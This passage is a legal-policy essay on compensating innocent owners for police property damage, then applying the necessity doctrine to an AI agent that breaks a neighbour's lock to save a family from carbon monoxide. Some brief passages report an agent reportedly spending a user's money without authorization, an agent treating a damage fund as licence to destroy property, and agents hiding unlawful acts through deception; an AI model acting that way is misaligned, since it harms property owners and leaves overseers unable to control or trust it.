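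Most claims were far smaller than Baker's. The median was $1,260, and about one in ten was for $10,000 or more. Only 12 per cent involved tactical raids. A typical claim was for a door or fence that officers broke while looking for a suspect or answering an emergency call. Claims for damaged vehicles were also common, including cars that police hit on their way to a call.

Local governments denied 60 per cent of the claims whose outcome the researchers could determine. More than 90 per cent of claimants were not the target of the police action, and most of those had no connection with the target. Governments denied 41 per cent of claims from these unconnected owners. Denial rates varied widely from place to place. In Austin, Texas, the *American-Statesman* newspaper found 135 claims for damage to buildings over six years, and the city had refused to pay any of them.

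These figures do not show how often cities refuse to pay for necessary and deliberate damage by police, which is what the Takings Clause cases are about. If a police officer carelessly hits a parked car, its owner has an ordinary negligence claim. Cities probably pay such claims more readily than claims for a door that officers broke on purpose, so the 41 per cent may understate how often innocent owners go unpaid after a raid. But some of the rejected claims may have been false or exaggerated, since the researchers could count refusals without deciding which claims deserved payment.

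### Cost

Warren and colleagues calculate that paying every claim in full, whatever its merits, would cost a municipality about $6,500 a year on average. With roughly 1.3 claims per jurisdiction each year, that implies an average claim of about $5,000, which is four times the median because a few large claims raise the average. A town could go for years without a large claim and then receive a bill like Lech's for nearly $400,000. But towns face the same problem with lawsuits over road accidents, and they often buy insurance or pool the risk with other towns.

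A more serious objection is that a constitutional duty to compensate could increase the number of claims. Owners who expect a refusal may not bother to file, and those whose claims were worthless under the old rule would have a reason to hire a lawyer. If the number of claims tripled and their average size stayed the same, the average jurisdiction would still pay only about $20,000 a year, which is not much for a city with a large police department. The cost of disputing the claims could matter more.

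Smith and colleagues report that the Seventh Circuit in *Hadley* thought the plaintiff's proposed rule would be very difficult to administer. Courts would have to decide who counts as innocent, for example. Baker and Pena plainly do, but a landlord may have ignored signs that a tenant was dealing drugs, and a parent may have known that the police were looking for a son. Courts would also have to separate the damage done by the police from that done by the suspect. These are real difficulties, though judges routinely handle similar ones in negligence cases. The Second Restatement's exception for owners who caused the danger themselves would be a reasonable place to start.

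### Policing

Governments fear that police will hesitate to act if their city has to pay for the damage, just as judges once worried that mayors would hesitate to make firebreaks. Some supporters of compensation think the present rule gives police too little reason for restraint, and National Review's *When the Police Wreck Your Home by Mistake* (2024) argues that agencies that don't have to pay "lose an incentive to be measured in their responses".

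In a hypothetical standoff, police can safely either wait overnight, which costs $4,000 in overtime, or fill the house with tear gas, which does $30,000 of damage. Gas is cheaper for the city if it does not compensate the owner, but waiting is cheaper if it does, and waiting also wastes less overall. If a hostage might die during the night, the police should go in whatever the house is worth, but a chief with a tight budget might wait anyway if the city has to pay for the damage.

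Warren and colleagues believe that compensation is unlikely to restrain police. In hundreds of claims, owners said that officers had told them how to ask for compensation, or even that the city would pay. The researchers infer that the officers knew their city might bear the cost and went ahead regardless. This evidence is weak, because an officer may say such things to calm an upset owner without knowing the city's policy, and because the records contain only cases in which police did cause damage, not ones in which they decided against it. If officers do ignore the cost to the city, a duty to pay will not endanger hostages, but it will not make raids less destructive either.

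Individual officers do not pay under any of these proposals, so the effect on them would depend on whether the city charges compensation to the police department's budget and whether commanders care about that expense. Fairness to innocent owners is therefore the strongest argument for paying them, rather than better policing.

### Insurance and the suspect

Most American home insurance policies exclude damage that the government causes, as Sotomayor noted in 2024. This weakens the argument a city might make that owners should insure their own homes because they know what the contents are worth. Baker's and Pena's insurers paid nothing, although Hadley's and Wegner's paid part of the loss. An owner who buys ordinary cover is in much the same position as one who buys none, and may not find out until after the raid. Legislators could require insurers to cover police damage, which would spread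 the cost among homeowners instead of taxpayers. That would leave out people with no insurance, such as many tenants who lose everything they own when police gas a rented house.

Governments can also argue, with some justification, that the suspect is to blame. Little chose to take a kidnapped girl to Baker's house and threatened a shootout with the police, who would not have damaged the house otherwise. Baker would have had a good moral claim against him, and probably a legal one. But Little was dead, and the man who hid in Pena's shop had escaped. Even a suspect who survives and goes to prison is unlikely to have $60,000 to pay the owner.

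The suspect's guilt does not explain why the owner should bear the loss when the suspect can't pay. The city could compensate the owner and then try to recover the money from the suspect. It has lawyers, can wait longer for its money, and can spread an unpaid debt among all its residents. The argument from the suspect's guilt fails altogether in Hadley's case, because Thomas never came near her house and the police went there because of their own mistake.

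## Can an AI system act first and pay afterwards?

Vicki Baker accepted that the police had to damage her house, but she wanted the city to pay for the damage. A similar rule could apply to AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks without a person approving each step. In a real emergency, an agent could enter, use or damage a stranger's property without consent, as long as someone compensates the owner.

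Suppose an AI agent controls the alarms and heating in a family's basement flat. One night during a blizzard, carbon monoxide starts to build up while the family is asleep. Snow has blocked the front door, the windows have bars, and the only other way out is through a neighbour's storeroom, which has a steel door with an electronic lock. The agent calls the fire brigade, which is 25 minutes away, and the neighbour, who doesn't answer. It could then sound the alarm and send the lock a command that opens the door but burns out the electronics, which cost $400 to replace.

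### Necessity in writing about AI

No published work appears to apply *Vincent* to an AI agent, so any application has to be inferred from the older cases. Philosophers have used necessity to discuss self-driving cars, but their debate is about whom the car may injure, not who pays for property damage such as a broken lock. *Legal Necessity, Pareto Efficiency & Justified Killing in Autonomous Vehicle Collisions* (2018) responds to Santoni de Sio, who drew on the legal doctrine of necessity to suggest how a driverless car should behave when it can't avoid harming at least one person.

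A scenario in Bringsjord and colleagues' *Tentacular Artificial Intelligence, and the Architecture Thereof, Introduced* (2018) is closer to the basement flat. Carbon monoxide is rising in a house during a blizzard, the alarm's battery is dead, and the parents' phones are on "Do Not Disturb". The AI agent alerts the fire station but calculates that the crew may arrive too late. Every way of waking the family would break a legal prohibition in the household's contracts. The agent's moral obligation to save the family overrides these prohibitions, so it turns on the bedroom television at full volume and flashes a warning.

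Nobody outside the house loses anything in that scenario, so there is no neighbour to compensate. The scenario also presents the emergency as a conflict between morality and law. There may be no such conflict when the obstacle is a neighbour's property, because necessity makes the entry lawful.

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that agents in high-stakes settings, especially government, should refuse to break important laws even when their users order them to. This rule alone would not stop the agent from opening the storeroom, but the agent would need to predict whether a court would accept the emergency. O'Keefe and colleagues consider letting agents act on such predictions, as long as they don't count on hiding evidence or bribing a judge. Predictions about necessity would often be uncertain, because American courts have rarely applied the Restatement's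 rule. The paper leaves open when an agent may do something it predicts is unlawful, though it suggests the answer is "probably not 'never'".

Another approach is to estimate what the people affected would have agreed to. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) recommends this when real bargaining would be too slow or costly. Under one formula in the paper, the best arrangement is the one with the highest product of everyone's gains, compared with having no agreement. Suppose a burst pipe threatens $10,000 of the family's belongings, and the agent can save them by doing $400 of damage to the storeroom. If the family pays $400, the neighbour gains nothing and the product is zero. The product is highest at a payment of $5,200, which leaves each side $4,800 better off.

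That is thirteen times what the neighbour would get under the American rule. In the imaginary bargain, the neighbour can charge for agreeing because they can refuse, but necessity removes the power to refuse. Levine and colleagues would also let AI systems follow simple rules in place of a bargain, and such rules suit an emergency better. For example, the residents of a building could agree that any household's agent may open a storeroom to save a life if that household pays for the lock.

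### What the doctrine takes for granted

The necessity doctrine relies on a real or apparent danger and on harm proportionate to that danger. It also relies on an owner who finds out what happened, a court that can review it, and someone with the money to pay.

A faulty sensor could give a false gas reading, so the agent should at least check a second sensor. Proportion is easy to judge when the choice is between a $400 lock and a family's lives, but much harder when the agent has to weigh the family's furniture against the contents of a storeroom it has no information about.

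The agent could notify the owner faster than most people would, because it can message the neighbour within seconds. It could also open and close a lock without damaging it or leaving a visible trace. O'Keefe and colleagues warn that unlawful acts by agents may be hard to detect, especially as the systems get better at deception. Anyone who lets an agent rely on necessity should therefore require it to notify the owner, even if it does no damage.

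A court would need a record of the sensor readings, the calls and the alternatives the agent considered. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) write in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* that people need to understand why an agent made a decision to assign liability for it or contest it.

### Who would owe the $400?

The AI agent can't owe the money. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) explains that current law treats AI as property, which nobody can sue, and that Idaho and Utah have passed statutes denying AI personhood. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) found the same classification everywhere the law has ruled on the matter. According to that paper, when an object causes harm, courts trace responsibility to a person, such as a manufacturer or an animal's owner, or call the event an act of God.

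O'Keefe and colleagues would impose legal duties on AI agents directly, without making them legal persons. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado 2025) compares such agents with existing legal actors that have duties but not full personality. But a duty to pay would not give the agent $400, so the neighbour would still need a claim against a person or a company.

If the father wakes up and tells the agent to open the door, he has used it much as he might use a crowbar, and under the Restatement he owes the $400. It is harder to say who owes the money if the agent opens the lock while everyone is asleep. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) describes several routes to liability. A user may be liable for carelessly choosing or supervising the agent, or vicariously liable, as an employer is for an employee's wrongs. A supplier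 may be liable for a defective product.

Most of these routes require something to have gone wrong. If the gas was real and the agent opened the only way out, nobody was careless and the product worked. Vicarious liability is more promising, but it normally makes an employer liable for a debt that the employee also owes, and the agent owes nothing. A court could deal with this by asking what a human caretaker would have owed for doing the same thing. In *Vincent*, the crew kept the ship at the dock and the company paid. The household is in a similar position because it benefited from what the agent did on its behalf. Lior (2024) supports this approach in general terms in *Holding AI Accountable*, which argues that it is a fallacy to treat AI systems as agents without a principal (the person or company an agent acts for).

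"Act of God" describes this event poorly, because the household installed a system that can control locks, and the system opened this one to save the family.

The table lists the likely results for the household, the operator (the company that runs the service) and the developer that built the agent. These results are inferences, because no court appears to have decided such a case.

| | The gas was real | The agent was wrong about the gas |
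|---|---|---|
| Household | Probably pays, because the agent acted for its benefit | May still have to pay, even if the mistake was reasonable |
| Operator | Probably owes nothing unless its contract says so | Pays if it ran the service carelessly |
| Developer | Probably owes nothing, because nothing was defective | Pays if a defect caused the mistake |

Christie would excuse the household when the gas was real, because lives were at stake.

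When the agent is wrong, the neighbour may struggle to prove who was at fault. Mukherjee and Chang describe how the user and the developer can each point to the agent's independence to avoid responsibility. The user can say they gave only a general instruction, and the developer can say it sold a general-purpose tool. Mukherjee and Chang suggest that courts examine the agent's goals, predictions and safeguards as evidence of the choices people made in building and using it. In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) thinks tort law needs only targeted changes, and would count inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. That could help a neighbour whose lock burned out because the developer had trained the agent on too few examples of faulty sensors.

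Gabison and Xian recommend that suppliers and users divide the liability by contract. The neighbour has not signed that contract, so it should not limit the neighbour's claim. A sensible contract would require the operator to pay the neighbour immediately and then let it recover the money from the household or the developer.

### An agent that judges its own emergency

The agent decides, on behalf of the people who benefit, whether its own action is necessary. A hiker who breaks into a cabin also judges whether that is necessary, and courts review the decision later. The agent's records could make that review easier than it is when a court has only a frightened hiker's memory. But O'Keefe and colleagues note the need to tell a good-faith reading of the law from a rationalisation, and the agent's own account of its reasons may not be enough for that. Sensor readings and phone records that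 the agent can't alter would be better evidence.

A court would also have to decide what counts as a reasonable mistake by software. The jury in *Rossi* could allow for the fear of an eight-year-old running from a dog, but there is no similar reason to excuse a program. The workshop's proceedings report that language models often judge reasonableness much as people do, but some scholars consider human behaviour too low a standard for AI. Under one proposal, an AI system acts unreasonably if its injury rate is higher than the combined rate for people and AI systems in the same activity. That might work for driving, but so few people break a neighbour's lock to escape gas that a court would have almost no injury data to compare the agent with.

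### The same mistake in many homes

Suppose a million homes use the same agent. Each year one of them has a real emergency like the family's, and one in 100,000 has a false alarm that looks identical to the agent. The agent will break eleven locks a year, ten of them needlessly, at a total cost of $4,400. That is very little for saving a family.

Now suppose a faulty update makes the agent misread the sensors in one home in a hundred on the same night. The agent breaks 10,000 locks and does $4 million of damage. It also makes 10,000 false calls to fire brigades, so people in real danger may have to wait. People misjudge emergencies too, but they rarely all make the same mistake at once.

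A developer can also correct every copy at once, which nobody can do with a million people. O'Keefe and colleagues see a similar advantage and danger in court rulings. If every agent followed the latest decision, a single judge could change how all of them behave, but a mistaken ruling would spread just as quickly. They suggest that a panel of district judges, chosen randomly from around the country, should hear such disputes first.

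The developer is the best party to pay for a shared error, because no household could have found or repaired the fault in the update. The operator should also pay without waiting for claims, since many neighbours won't sue over $400. But a company might not have $4 million, and insurance may not make it more careful. The workshop's proceedings describe doubts about whether insurers can price or reduce AI risks, partly because insurance seems to have done little to improve cybersecurity. Shared errors are particularly hard to insure because all the claims arrive together.

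### Harm that payment can't repair

The neighbour can replace a lock, but not a dog that runs out through the open door and disappears in the snow. The agent should avoid causing any loss that money can't repair when only the family's belongings are in danger, but the risk to the dog is worth taking when the family may die, even though no payment will fully compensate the neighbour.

An agent can't rely on private necessity to put a person in danger, because sections 197 and 263 of the Restatement give a privilege only over land and belongings. If the neighbour were asleep in the storeroom and opening the door would let the gas reach him, private necessity would not entitle the agent to open it. Paying his medical bills afterwards would not change that. For the same reason, *Vincent* does not support programming a car to hit one pedestrian instead of another and compensate the victim.

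The agent also should not use force against an owner who refuses, even though the 1965 Restatement would let a person push past him. A household robot that did the same could injure someone because of a faulty sensor.

### A budget for damage

Setting money aside for damage would make payment more certain. Mukherjee and Chang describe a Roman precedent, the *peculium*, a fund that a master let a slave manage. People who had dealt with the slave could claim against the master up to the value of the fund, or in full if the slave had acted on the master's orders. A household could give its agent a similar fund of $1,000 for emergencies. That would cover the lock, but if liability were limited to the fund, the neighbour would bear the rest of any larger loss.

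The agent might also treat the fund as permission to damage property. If it only compares costs, it will burn out a $400 lock to save $500 worth of the family's frozen food, which reduces the neighbour's right to keep people out to a right to be paid. There is already some reason to worry about agents with access to money. ARI's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025), a policy report, notes that OpenAI's experimental agent Operator reportedly spent a user's money without authorization, and that the same failure could have led to much larger losses.

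Under the American rule, the emergency has to justify the entry before any question of payment arises. An agent should likewise first decide whether there is an emergency, without considering how much money is in the fund, and only then use the cost of repairs to choose the least damaging way to act.

Instructions to the agent may not be enough to guarantee this. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) propose treating the law on human agents as a list of harms to avoid and using software to prevent them. One of their tools is the API, the interface through which one program sends commands to another. The maker of the storeroom lock could design its API to accept an emergency command only when two independent gas sensors report danger, however much money the agent has. The lock would then stay shut if the agent tried to open it to save frozen food, but it would also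 stay shut during a real leak if one sensor had failed.
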